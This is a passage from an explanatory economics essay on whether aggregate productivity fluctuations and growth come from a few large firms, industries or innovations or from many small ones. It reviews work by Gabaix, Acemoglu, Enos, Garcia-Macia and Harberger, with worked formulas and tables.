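Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2018), in *Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations*, accept Gabaix's mathematics but doubt that the shocks have much to do with productivity. When they repeated his regressions using his own residual, they explained 43 per cent of the variation in GDP growth. When they recalculated the residual without limiting extreme values, the figure fell to 17 per cent. When they also compared the large firms with the average of all firms in the data, it fell to 7 per cent and the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

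The paper then replaced productivity growth with investment growth, which it treats as a sign of demand. With all firms included and no limits on extreme values, investment growth explained 18 per cent. Simulations of interacting firms and banks gave a similar pattern, in which investment shocks mattered but productivity shocks did not.

The main issue is how to treat extreme values. Dosi and colleagues object to shrinking the largest shocks before testing whether shocks matter, since the largest should matter most. Gabaix did this because many extreme values come from mergers, which can double a company's sales without making anyone more productive. Dosi and colleagues also seem to have misread the procedure. They describe it as adjusting the top and bottom fifths of the observations, but Gabaix's footnote describes a cap on any growth rate more than 20 percentage points from the average,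 which would affect far fewer firms if their volatility is about 12 per cent.

Even so, a result that depends this much on how outliers are handled is fragile. Investment is also an imperfect measure of demand, since a firm may invest to install new technology. The evidence that large firms move GDP is fairly good, but the evidence that they do so by becoming more productive is much weaker. Gabaix's formula applies to both productivity and demand shocks.

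### Shocks that travel along supply chains

In November 2008 the head of Ford asked the US Senate to rescue his rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared so many suppliers, he argued, that the collapse of either rival would disrupt Ford's factories within days or even hours. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) uses this episode to introduce a theory of how shocks spread between industries.

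They compare three patterns of supply. In the first, no industry buys from any other. In the second, every industry buys equally from all the rest. Independent shocks cancel at the square-root rate in both, even though the second economy has every possible link. In the third pattern, which they call a star, one industry supplies all the others. A shock to that industry reaches all of them, and adding more customer industries does not dilute it. Unequal importance among suppliers therefore prevents cancellation, regardless of the number of links.

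Acemoglu and colleagues then examined purchases among more than 400 US industries in 1997. They measured how much each industry supplied directly to others and how important its customers were as suppliers. An industry that sells only to steelmakers can matter to the whole economy because so many other industries need steel. The second measure followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.18, close to Zipf's law.

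If the same pattern holds at finer levels of detail, dividing the economy into a hundred times as many industries would at most halve its volatility, whereas under the square-root rule it would cut volatility by a factor of ten. Economists had already debated this in the late 1990s, when Michael Horvath's model produced realistic fluctuations from separate shocks to 36 industries and Bill Dupor replied that the fluctuations would nearly vanish if the model divided the economy more finely. Dupor would have been right if the industries had been similarly important.

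Supply links also make industries rise and fall together even when the original shocks are independent. Gabaix describes a model in which every shock begins in one firm, yet more than 90 per cent of the variation in output looks like common movement. Most industries can therefore shrink in the same year without a common shock hitting them all.

### Where Hulten's theorem fails

In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, important suppliers also have large sales, so Hulten's weights already reflect their position. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that these weights are reliable only for small shocks. They compare Walmart with the US electricity industry. Each has sales of roughly 4 per cent of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem the same shock to either should have the same effect. But a large disruption to electricity would do more harm, because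 factories have to stop without power, whereas Walmart's shoppers can go to another store.

The difference appears in how the weights themselves change. When something essential becomes scarce, its price rises so much that buyers spend a larger part of their income on it, and each further loss does more damage than the last. For a larger shock, a better approximation uses the average of the weight before and after:

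growth of GDP ≈ ½ × (sales share before + sales share after) × productivity growth of the industry

Suppose electricity productivity falls by 10 per cent. If electricity's sales stay at 4 per cent of GDP, GDP falls by 0.4 per cent. If scarcity pushes those sales up to 12 per cent of GDP, the average weight is 8 per cent and the loss doubles to 0.8 per cent. When Baqaee and Farhi made this kind of correction for the oil shocks of the 1970s, their estimate of the damage rose from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output.

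A breakthrough in one industry tends to raise total output by less than Hulten's theorem implies, while a disaster lowers it by more. When electricity becomes cheap and plentiful, for example, other inputs limit what factories can make, and electricity's sales share shrinks.

For a single firm the pattern tends to reverse, because rival firms in an industry sell similar things. Customers leave a firm that does badly, which limits the harm, and move to one that does well, which spreads the benefit of its better methods. So a large improvement at one firm can add more to GDP than you would expect from its initial sales, at least until limits elsewhere in the economy hold back its whole industry.

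### When the shocks are not independent

Everything so far has assumed that firms' shocks are independent at the start. Suppose instead that every pair of firms has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that their shocks are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of GDP growth now includes a term for each pair. If the firms' shares of output are *w*<sub>i</sub>, then

σ²<sub>GDP</sub> = σ² × ( Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>² + *r* × Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>j</sub> )

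The first sum is *h*². Since the shares add up to 1, the second sum is 1 − *h*². Rearranging and taking the square root gives

σ<sub>GDP</sub> = σ × √( *r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*² )

Adding firms, or making them more equal, can reduce *h* almost to zero but does not change *r*, so volatility cannot fall below σ × √*r*. The table shows the result when each firm's volatility is 12 per cent.

| Correlation between firms (*r*) | GDP volatility, a million equal firms | GDP volatility, *h* of 5.3% |
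|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

At a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any two companies' accounts, GDP is more than four times as volatile as it would be if the firms' changes were independent. It also hardly matters whether the firms are equal in size, because with an *h* of 5.3 per cent, a correlation of only 0.003 adds as much variance as all the inequality in firm size. The formula requires shares that add up to 1. Hulten's sales weights add up to about 1.8 for the United States, so using them would make the effect of correlation even larger.

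Gabaix measured the average correlation among the 100 largest US firms as 0.023 for sales per employee, 0.033 for employment and 0.073 for sales. These are small correlations for any two firms, as he says, but if 0.023 applied to every pair of firms in the country, volatility would be 1.9 per cent, three times the result for independent firms. The true correlation of shocks may well be lower, because his formula does not subtract the firms' normal growth, so companies that grow at the same steady rate count as correlated. Some of the remaining correlation could come from supply links, which spread trouble from one firm to another.

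These difficulties explain why the argument over Gabaix's third has lasted so long. A very small error in separating common from individual shocks can change the answer completely. The difficulties also show that separate changes in many firms add up to a smooth total only if no firm is too large and the firms don't depend too heavily on the same things, such as oil, bank credit or an AI model that they all rent.

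### From one year to several decades

Both formulas describe how far growth strays from its normal rate in a single year. They don't determine the normal rate, because the shocks average zero by definition. Over longer periods, the shocks matter less relative to normal growth. If yearly shocks of 0.63 per cent are independent and permanent, they add up to a typical deviation of about 3 per cent after 25 years, because good and bad years partly cancel. Normal growth of 2 per cent a year would make the economy 64 per cent larger over the same period.

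Many of the shocks are temporary. General Motors' sales rose by 36 per cent in 1971, after the strike ended, so although the strike may explain half of one year's poor growth, it had almost no effect on growth over the decade. A successful new product may bring a lasting gain, but a regression on yearly GDP does not distinguish between the two kinds of shock.

You can't tell how big an invention is from the size of the shock to a firm that adopts it. If all firms adopt the same method but each does so in a different year, as in one version of the invented economy, each adoption enters the formula as a separate small shock.

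## Whether progress comes from many small innovations or a few large ones

Economists can learn little about the size of inventions from shocks to firms, so they have also tried to measure the inventions themselves. They have tracked costs inside factories, inferred improvements from the growth and decline of firms, and estimated the value of individual patents and papers. Hanson relies on this literature when he writes that most of the value in innovation usually lies in many small innovations. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said more loosely that most innovation is "lots of little things", with a few bigger things once in a while.

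The looser version is easy to accept because it could mean only that small innovations are more numerous. Even with a thousand small innovations for every large one, a country could owe most of its progress to the large ones. The claim that small innovations contribute most of the value is harder to establish, and the evidence on it is mixed.

### Cheaper rayon

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied why costs fell at several plants where the chemical company Du Pont made rayon, an artificial fibre produced from wood pulp. Du Pont gave him free access to thirty years of the plants' cost records and let him question its staff. He estimated how much of the fall in costs came from technical change and how much from economies of scale, and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. Economists usually cite the book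 for its finding that the minor technical changes together saved more than the major ones.

Cost records include the effects of changes too small to be patented or reported in newspapers. But a study based on these records starts with a product that already exists. Chemists had invented rayon before Du Pont made any, so the calculation excludes the value of having rayon at all. A change may also be called "minor" because it was easy to think of, even if it saved a lot of money.

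### Better ways to make petrol

Petroleum refining provides a more detailed test, because it had several major inventions in a row. Refiners make petrol from heavy oil by "cracking", which splits large molecules into smaller ones. The first commercially successful process, named after the refinery manager William Burton, began operating in 1913, and eight more followed by 1950. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, divided the history of each process into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, which covers all later improvement until a better process takes over.

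Enos measured the labour, fuel, raw material and capital that each process needed to make enough petrol for a fixed amount of transport. The next table shows his figures as percentage changes. The "Tube and Tank" process ran continuously, whereas Burton's had to stop every day or so for cleaning. Houdry's process used a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction). The Fluid process used a powdered catalyst that behaves like a liquid.

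| Change | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton improves, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Tube and Tank replaces Burton, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% | −31% |
| Tube and Tank improves, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
| Houdry replaces Tube and Tank, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% | +43% |
| Houdry improves, then Fluid replaces it, 1938–42 | −83% | +128% | −26% | −38% |
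| Fluid improves, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

Most of the savings came while refiners were improving a process they already had. When they switched from Burton's process to Tube and Tank, they needed more labour and slightly more raw material. Switching to Houdry's process saved a great deal of fuel but increased every other input. Enos had no figures for Houdry's process at the end of its life, so the fifth row combines the changes from improving it with those from replacing it.

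Between 1913 and 1955, the labour needed fell to 1/140 of its original level. Measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives every halving the same weight, the three improvement phases in the table account for 72 per cent of that fall, 80 per cent of the saving in fuel, 98 per cent of the saving in raw material and 49 per cent of the saving in capital. The capital figure is probably too low, because Enos gives capital in current dollars and the cost of building refinery equipment more than doubled between 1942 and 1955. The amount of equipment needed per unit of petrol therefore probably fell in the last phase.

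Enos concluded that the beta phase was as significant as the alpha phase, and that inputs seemed to fall more when refiners improved a process than when they replaced it. Of the studies here, this is the best direct evidence for Hanson's view, though it has three weaknesses.

Enos chose only successful processes from one industry. He also counted larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries, and greater skill in operating the equipment as improvements, so some of the gain in the beta phase came from building larger plants of the same kind.

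The more serious difficulty is that Enos compared each new process with the old one at the time the new one was introduced. Refiners adopt a new process about when it becomes competitive with the old one, which has had years of improvement by then, so the first version of the new process will rarely look much better. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, a study from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, the Fluid process was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. Its potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of them as brilliant as the original idea. Enos's method would count almost no contribution from such an invention at its introduction.

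Enos dated the end of each beta phase to when improvement had virtually stopped. Without a new process, costs might have stayed where they were. The large inventions made further savings possible through small ones. In that case, the two contributions can't be neatly separated, just as you can't say what share of a field's area is due to its length.

The alpha phase also took more than one step. Houdry first made petrol from heavy oil with a catalyst in 1927, and the first commercial plant opened nine years later. The number of large inventions is uncertain too. Four continuous processes came into use between 1920 and 1922, but their costs were almost identical by the time they went out of use, so a historian could count them as four innovations or as four versions of one.

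### Growth from firms that improve their own products

Rayon and petrol are two products out of many thousands. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) uses Census records of all private US businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013, and distinguishes three sources of growth. A firm can improve a product it already sells, take over another firm's product by making a better version (which economists call creative destruction), or introduce a kind of product that nobody sold before.

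The records show how many people each firm employs, but not what it invents. The three economists therefore built a model in which a firm's employment depends on the number and quality of its products. A firm usually grows a little when it improves its own product, but grows a lot when it captures a rival's product, and the rival shrinks or closes. The economists could then use the pattern of job gains and losses to estimate how common each kind of innovation is.

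Neither of the two main sources of growth, creative destruction and firms' improvement of their own products, could explain the pattern alone. If all growth came from creative destruction, a large firm would close only if it lost all its products at about the same time. The average large firm was about 16 times the size of the average small one, so large firms would almost never close. In reality, about 6 per cent of them closed each year, compared with about 8 per cent of small firms. If all growth came from firms improving their own products, no firm would close and none would lose more than a quarter of its workers in five years.

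Garcia-Macia and colleagues chose the mixture that best matched the records:

| Share of TFP growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improve their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New kinds of product | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

The model may still exaggerate creative destruction. Firms that grew to less than three times their earlier size created 36 per cent of new jobs in the records for 2003–13, but only 21 per cent in the model. Some of the model's creative destruction probably represents more modest growth.

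Klenow and Li's *Innovative Growth Accounting* (2020) used a different method, which follows the opening, closing and growth of individual plants, and also found that most growth came from firms improving their own products. But it found a larger role for young firms. In its estimates, firms up to five years old account for almost half of growth, three times their share of employment, while large established firms contribute only a tenth. In the earlier study, firms less than five years old contributed between 21 and 33 per cent. The evidence for the importance of own-product improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for the importance of old firms.

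These results show who improves products but don't measure how large the improvements are, so they don't prove that most innovations are small. In the model, which Garcia-Macia and colleagues also describe in a 2016 draft, an improvement has the same average size whether a firm makes it to its own product or to a rival's.

The model's average improvement of 7.5 per cent for 1983–93 follows almost entirely from the growth rate, so it doesn't show whether real firms made that gain in one step or in fifty. TFP rose by about 8.6 per cent every five years, and in the model somebody improves each product once in that time. Subtracting the part due to new kinds of product leaves about 7.5 per cent for each improvement.

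The results also don't show where the ideas came from. If thousands of firms became a little more efficient by installing computers, the model would count thousands of cases of a firm improving its own products, even though the gains depended on a few inventions in electronics.

### What the top 1 per cent is worth

To measure the size of innovations directly, economists ask how much of the total value belongs to the most valuable few. The answer depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the values follow a power law with exponent *a*, which must be greater than 1 for this calculation. The share of total value held by the top fraction *p* of innovations is then

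share of the top *p* = *p*<sup>1 − 1/*a*</sup>

If the least valuable innovation is worth 1, a fraction *x*<sup>−*a*</sup> of innovations are worth more than *x*, so the top fraction *p* are those worth more than *p*<sup>−1/*a*</sup>. Innovations worth more than *x* account for a share *x*<sup>1−*a*</sup> of the total value. Substituting *p*<sup>−1/*a*</sup> for *x* gives the formula for the top fraction's share, *p*<sup>1−1/*a*</sup>. For the top 1 per cent and an exponent *a* of 1.5, the share is 0.01<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 22 per cent.

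A lognormal distribution needs a different formula:

share of the top *p* = Φ(*s* − *z*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of value, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve where the top fraction *p* begins (2.33 for the top 1 per cent). Φ gives the proportion of that curve below a given point.

| Distribution of value | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Proportion of innovations that supply half the value |
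|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 3 | 5% | 22% | 35% |
| Lognormal, *s* = 1.14 | 12% | 44% | 13% |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 13% |
| Power law, exponent 1.1 | 66% | 81% | 0.05% |

Hanson's claim is plainly true if the exponent is 3, because most of the value then lies outside the top 10 per cent of innovations, but it is false if the exponent is 1.1, because the largest 1 in 2,000 innovations then supply half the value. In the two middle cases, the answer depends on which innovations count as small. Those outside the top 1 per cent hold well over half the value, but those outside the top 10 per cent hold only a little more than half.

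### Patents and their owners' profits

Patents are the usual evidence that progress comes from a few large innovations. Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on the returns to inventions by companies and universities. The most valuable 10 per cent of inventions earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the total returns, depending on the data set.

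If the values follow a power law, the top 1 per cent's share is the square of the top 10 per cent's share, so those figures give a range of 23 to 86 per cent. If the values are lognormal, the range is 14 to 67 per cent. Even 14 per cent is well above the 5 per cent that a power law with an exponent of 3 would give.

In *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited* (2007), Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen focused on the most valuable inventions. They found that most of the distribution resembles a lognormal, but very large values are more common than they would be in a lognormal. Among the largest values, they estimated a power-law exponent of around 0.7 for financial returns and between 3 and 5 for the number of times later patents cite a patent.

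With an exponent below 1, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of a real sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows and eventually includes an invention worth far more than the others. This pattern must break down at some point, because no invention can be worth more than the whole economy. The estimate also depends on a few very large values, some of which are patent owners' guesses about what their patents are worth. The figure of 0.7 is therefore imprecise, but the evidence clearly suggests that value is concentrated in a few large inventions.

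 Money is much more concentrated than citations.

Leonid Kogan and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated the value of US patents from 1926 to 2010 using the stock market instead of owners' guesses. They looked at how a company's share price moved in the days after it received a patent. Patents that investors valued highly also tended to receive more citations later. When a company received several patents on the same day, the method divided the gain equally among them, which hides some of the inequality in value between patents.

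Bryan Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of patents since 1840. They counted a patent as important if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, and they called the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs. This method is good for finding when and where important patents appeared, but it can't show that breakthroughs supply most of the value of innovation, because similarity in wording doesn't measure money or productivity.

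### Citations to scientific papers

Citations are less concentrated. *Universality of Citation Distributions* (Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano, 2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, papers in very different fields followed nearly the same lognormal curve, with a variance of about 1.3. This gives a standard deviation *s* of 1.14, the lognormal case in the table. The top 1 per cent of papers therefore receive about 12 per cent of citations, and the bottom half about 13 per cent. The lognormal curve excludes papers with no citations, so the true inequality is somewhat greater.

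Hanson told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. That is a reasonable description of the top 1 per cent, but the top 10 per cent receive nearly half. The reference page *Lumpiness* raises the questions of why he regards such unequal distributions as not lumpy and how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. There is no standard threshold, so the citation shares are more informative than whether the distribution is called lumpy.

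Citations may also understate how much the best work matters. Hanson notes that a paper's citations might depend on its rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. Every field would then have a similar citation curve, even if some fields depended on a few huge discoveries. He thinks this is unlikely, but the gap that Silverberg and Verspagen found between patents' citations and their financial returns suggests that citations do understate differences in value, at least for patents.

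### Unequal values without a dominant innovation

The values of innovations can be very unequal without there being a lump, a single innovation that supplies a large share of total progress. For example, the top 1 per cent of a million innovations is still 10,000 innovations. The next table gives the largest innovation's share of total progress if the values follow a power law exactly, as firm sizes did in the earlier example of Zipf's law.

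| Exponent | Largest of 100 innovations | Largest of 10,000 | Largest of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1.1 | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 35% | 34% |

With an exponent of 1.5, one innovation can supply almost a tenth of the progress in a narrow field with 100 innovations, but only 0.3 per cent in an economy with a million. Petroleum cracking had nine major processes in four decades, so each could matter greatly to refiners but barely affect national productivity. This difference in scale resolves much of the apparent conflict between dramatic histories of single technologies and smooth national figures.

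The last row is the exception, because if the exponent is about 0.7, the largest innovation supplies about a third of the total however many others there are. Averaging over more innovations would then never make progress smooth. So it matters more whether the exponent for the largest innovations is above or below 1 than whether the top 1 per cent holds 12 or 22 per cent.

### Why factories and patents give different answers

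Part of the disagreement comes from how people count. Suppose the first version of a new process saves $10 million a year, and fifty later refinements save another $1 million each. The original invention supplies a sixth of the $60 million if you count each change separately, and all of it if you credit the refinements to the invention. Enos counted them separately. An investor who values a patent at least partly combines them, because the price includes profits that the owner expects from later versions.

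Patent data also exclude many innovations because, as Garcia-Macia and colleagues point out, many innovative firms do not patent, particularly outside manufacturing. Suppose the top 1 per cent of patents hold 22 per cent of the value of all patents, and unpatented improvements are worth as much in total as patented ones. The top patents then account for 11 per cent of the value of all innovation. If the unpatented improvements are mostly minor changes like those in the rayon plants, patent data overstate the role of large innovations. But some large innovations also go unpatented, such as new ways to organise a shop or a factory.

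The profit an invention brings its owner can also differ greatly from its value to society. Enos estimated that Houdry's process returned $39 million to the company that developed it, while Tube and Tank returned $300 million to Standard Oil of New Jersey. The figures are crude, and the second includes the return on the plants themselves. Yet Houdry's process was more original, and Tube and Tank was one of four similar processes that appeared within about two years. Enos suggests that the largest firms earn the most because they can use an innovation most widely.

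If Tube and Tank had never existed, refiners could have used one of the other three, so society would have lost much less than $300 million. Some of an innovator's profit also comes at the expense of its rivals, and Kogan and colleagues found that firms tend to shrink when their competitors innovate. For both reasons, private returns can overstate the importance of the top inventions. They can also understate it, because customers and imitators may gain far more from a major invention than its owner does.

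The evidence for Hanson's claim is strongest when the claim is about refinement. In rayon and petroleum, improving existing methods produced at least as much of the measured savings as introducing new ones. The evidence is much weaker when the claim is about separate inventions ranked by value, since the top tenth of patents earn roughly half of the returns or more. The opposite claim, that one invention usually dominates, is plausible in a narrow field with few innovations. For a whole economy, it holds only if the exponent is close to or below 1, and the only evidence here for an exponent that low comes from private financial returns.

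## How unevenly productivity growth is spread across industries

Even if no single innovation dominates an economy's progress, most of the gains could still come from a few industries. The economist Arnold Harberger argued that they usually do. In his 1998 presidential address to the American Economic Association, he contrasted growth that resembles yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise evenly, with growth that resembles mushrooms, which pop up almost overnight in places that are hard to predict. He favoured the mushroom image, partly because the first industry estimates of TFP growth he saw struck him as highly concentrated.

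He preferred to call TFP growth "real cost reduction", which brings to mind a manager finding a way to make the same goods with less labour or machinery. The term also suggests comparing industries in money terms, as Wirkierman (2014) explains in *Yeasty vs. mushroom-like patterns of hyper-integrated productivity growth*. If an industry starts with value added of $200 billion and its TFP rises by 2 per cent, it has cut its real costs by $4 billion. Economists can add up these amounts and see which industries contributed most.

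In a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Harberger attributes these savings to "1001 different causes". One industry might reorganise its deliveries while another finds a better catalyst, and neither change helps the other. He thought a yeast-like pattern would fit better with broad externalities, benefits that reach people who didn't pay for them. If productivity grew mainly because the general stock of knowledge grew, every industry could draw on that knowledge and all would improve at similar rates. But he conceded that 1001 separate causes might also happen to spread growth evenly across the economy.

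### Drawing a Harberger diagram

Harberger's diagram shows how concentrated the gains are. It orders industries from the fastest TFP growth to the slowest, then plots their cumulative share of total value added on the horizontal axis and their cumulative contribution to national TFP growth on the vertical axis. Each industry's contribution is its TFP growth multiplied by its share of value added. The next table shows the calculation for five invented industries, one of which has falling productivity.

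| Industry | Share of value added | TFP growth | Contribution (percentage points) | Cumulative share | Cumulative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Shops | 25% | 2% | 0.50 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Farming | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 40% | 1.10 |
| Other services | 40% | 0.5% | 0.20 | 80% | 1.30 |
| Construction | 20% | −1.5% | −0.30 | 100% | 1.00 |

The last two columns give the points on the curve. It climbs steeply through electronics, flattens, peaks at 1.30 per cent and then drops to 1.00 per cent, the growth of national TFP. Electronics and shops have 30 per cent of value added, but their contributions equal the national total because the loss in construction cancels the gains in farming and other services. If TFP had grown by 1 per cent in all five industries, the curve would be a straight line from zero to the same end point.

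The more the curve bulges above the diagonal, the more uneven the growth. The usual summary figure, the Harberger coefficient, divides the area between the curve and the diagonal by the whole area under the curve:

*H* = *V* / (*V* + *W*)

Here *V* is the area of the bulge, and *W* is the area of the triangle below the diagonal. The coefficient is 0 for perfectly even growth and approaches 1 as growth becomes more uneven. In the example, *V* is 0.515 and *W* is 0.5, so *H* is 0.51. If productivity in construction had stayed constant instead of falling, *H* would be 0.38 and national growth would be 1.3 per cent.

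The coefficient also depends on how fast the economy grows. If TFP growth in every industry were one percentage point higher, the gaps between industries and *V* would stay the same, but *W* would double and the coefficient would fall from 0.51 to 0.34. The coefficient can therefore fall without industries becoming more alike.

### What the industry data show

Harberger's diagrams for the United States cover 1948 to 1985. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) describes them as mushroom-shaped, meaning that relatively few industries supply most of the growth while TFP falls in many others. Harberger concluded that a small to modest fraction of industries can account for all the growth in a period, while gains and losses in the rest cancel out. He also thought that the industries with falling TFP explained much of the variation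 in national TFP growth.

Inklaar and Timmer (2007), in *Of yeast and mushrooms*, compared the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands from 1987 to 2003. Investment in computers and communications equipment, and in other capital, was spread fairly evenly across industries, but TFP growth was much more concentrated. After 1995, TFP growth slowed in the continental European countries and came from fewer industries. In the English-speaking countries it sped up and spread to more industries, especially after 2000. Inklaar and Timmer suggest that firms there were belatedly benefiting from intangible investments that complemented their computers.

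The contrast between investment and TFP comes partly from accounting. When a computer maker produces a much faster machine at the same cost, its own TFP rises. When a shop buys the machine, statisticians record more capital in the shop, and the shop's TFP rises only if its output grows by more than the extra capital accounts for. In estimates that Bakker and colleagues cite for US nonfarm business in 1995–2004, TFP growth in making information and communications technology contributed 0.72 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and TFP growth everywhere else contributed 0.90. Investment in the equipment contributed another 0.78 points, spread over many industries. A TFP diagram therefore shows which industries made the technical advance, but can leave out most of the industries that used it.

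Bakker and colleagues built new estimates for the early twentieth century that cover about 80 per cent of the US private economy. The table gives their Harberger coefficients and the two that Inklaar and Timmer calculated for the United States.

| Period | US private economy | US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1909–19 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1919–29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1929–41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
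| 1987–95 | 0.65 | – |
| 1995–2003 | 0.52 | – |

Before the Second World War, productivity growth was fairly even across industries, except in the decade of the First World War. It was most even in manufacturing in the 1920s. Harberger had expected growth in this earlier period to be concentrated in a few industries too. Comparisons between the early and late periods are rough because the two studies divide the economy differently. Merging two industries hides any difference between them, so a coarser division tends to give a lower coefficient.

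Both studies find that growth tends to be more even when it is faster. Some of that pattern would result simply from how the coefficient is calculated, and Wirkierman's figures show how much. He measured labour productivity, not TFP, and grouped workers, including those at suppliers, by the final product they help to make. The last column of the next table shows what the later coefficient would have been if productivity growth had sped up by the same amount in every group.

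| Country | Growth, 1995–2000 | Growth, 2000–05 | Coefficient, 1995–2000 | Coefficient, 2000–05 | Later coefficient with unchanged gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.94% | 2.21% | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Britain | 1.68% | 2.51% | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Japan | 1.20% | 3.44% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Growth became much more even only in the United States. In Britain, almost all of the fall in the coefficient came from faster growth, and in Japan the gaps between groups widened even though the coefficient fell.

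### Why the shape does not reveal the cause

Prado (2013), in *Yeast or mushrooms?*, applied Harberger's distinction to Swedish manufacturing over five periods from 1869 to 1912. Growth was mostly uneven across industries, the pattern Harberger compared to mushrooms. Prado argues that steam power, then at its peak, is therefore unlikely to have raised productivity evenly across Swedish industry. Growth was more even in the last period, and he suggests that the rapid spread of electricity may have contributed.

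This reasoning assumes that a broadly useful technology helps all industries about equally. Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio (2004), in *Yeast vs. Mushrooms*, object that industries differ in their ability to absorb new knowledge, so even a single common source can produce uneven growth. They set out a fuller model in *Modelling smooth and uneven cross-sectoral growth patterns* (2006), where the extreme case has only one source of progress:

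TFP growth of industry *i* = ε<sub>i</sub> × *a*

Here *a* is the rate at which the common technology improves, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the industry's response to it. Suppose *a* is 5 per cent a year and the responses are 2 in electronics, 0.4 in shops, 0.2 in farming, 0.1 in other services and −0.3 in construction, where builders have bought the new equipment but not yet learned to use it well. These numbers reproduce the five-industry table exactly. An economist who saw only the diagram could not tell this economy from one in which productivity growth in each of the five industries had a separate, unrelated cause.

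It is also realistic to expect firms to respond differently to the same new technology. They usually have to reorganise work, train staff and buy complementary equipment before it pays off, and how hard that is depends on their size and their workers' skills. Uneven growth is therefore weak evidence against a common source, though this objection doesn't show that there was one in Harberger's data or in Sweden.

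Evenly spread growth is just as ambiguous. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was very yeast-like in the 1920s, with a coefficient of 0.18, while factories were rapidly installing electric motors. Bakker and colleagues compared industries that added motors quickly with those that added them slowly, and estimated that electricity supplied only 28 per cent of manufacturing's TFP growth in that decade, including its indirect benefits. Electricity's contribution was also less even than total growth, with a coefficient of 0.30.

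So growth was even mostly because other improvements happened to be widespread. In the 1930s, for instance, railways closed unprofitable track, many of the least productive car plants shut for good, and chain stores and supermarkets replaced smaller shops. Bakker and colleagues conclude that Harberger was probably right about the 1001 causes, but wrong to expect them to produce uneven growth.

### Whether the same industries keep leading

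Harberger believed that the leading industries changed from one period to the next. He associated the 1920s with cars and rubber tyres, the 1930s with refrigerators and the 1940s with pharmaceuticals. The estimates for 1899–1941 mostly support him. Bakker and colleagues ranked industries by TFP growth in each of their four periods and compared each ranking with the next. The correlations were 0.4, 0.0 and 0.2, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Entertainment, electric utilities and transport equipment were regularly in the top five, but nine other industries appeared there at least once.

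The industry with the fastest TFP growth was never the one that contributed most to overall growth, because an industry's contribution also depends on its size. Wholesale and retail trade ranked only 24th for TFP growth over the whole period, but it made the largest contribution because it had 13.5 per cent of value added. Railways and food processing made the next largest contributions.

Computers are the major exception to the pattern of changing leadership in productivity growth. Baily (2023), in *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research*, used official US data to divide manufacturing's TFP growth among 19 industries. Between 1987 and 2019 manufacturing TFP grew by 1.377 per cent a year, and computers and electronics supplied 1.352 points of that, or 98 per cent. Ten other industries together added about 0.43 points and the remaining eight subtracted about 0.40, nearly cancelling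 out. Manufacturing supplied 43 per cent of TFP growth in US business, so computers and electronics, a fairly small industry, supplied roughly two-fifths of the US business total.

These figures depend on how statisticians value better computers. If a new machine is twice as good as an old one, they count it as more output, even if it sells for the same price. Some economists argue that the industry's falling prices should reduce its measured contribution, though Baily says most prefer the method he used.

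Computers and electronics no longer led from 2014 to 2019, when the industry subtracted 0.128 points a year from manufacturing's TFP growth. Manufacturing TFP as a whole fell by 0.242 per cent a year. Wood products made the largest positive contribution, 0.272 points, though it had subtracted slightly over the full period. Printing ranked last, compared with seventh over the full period.

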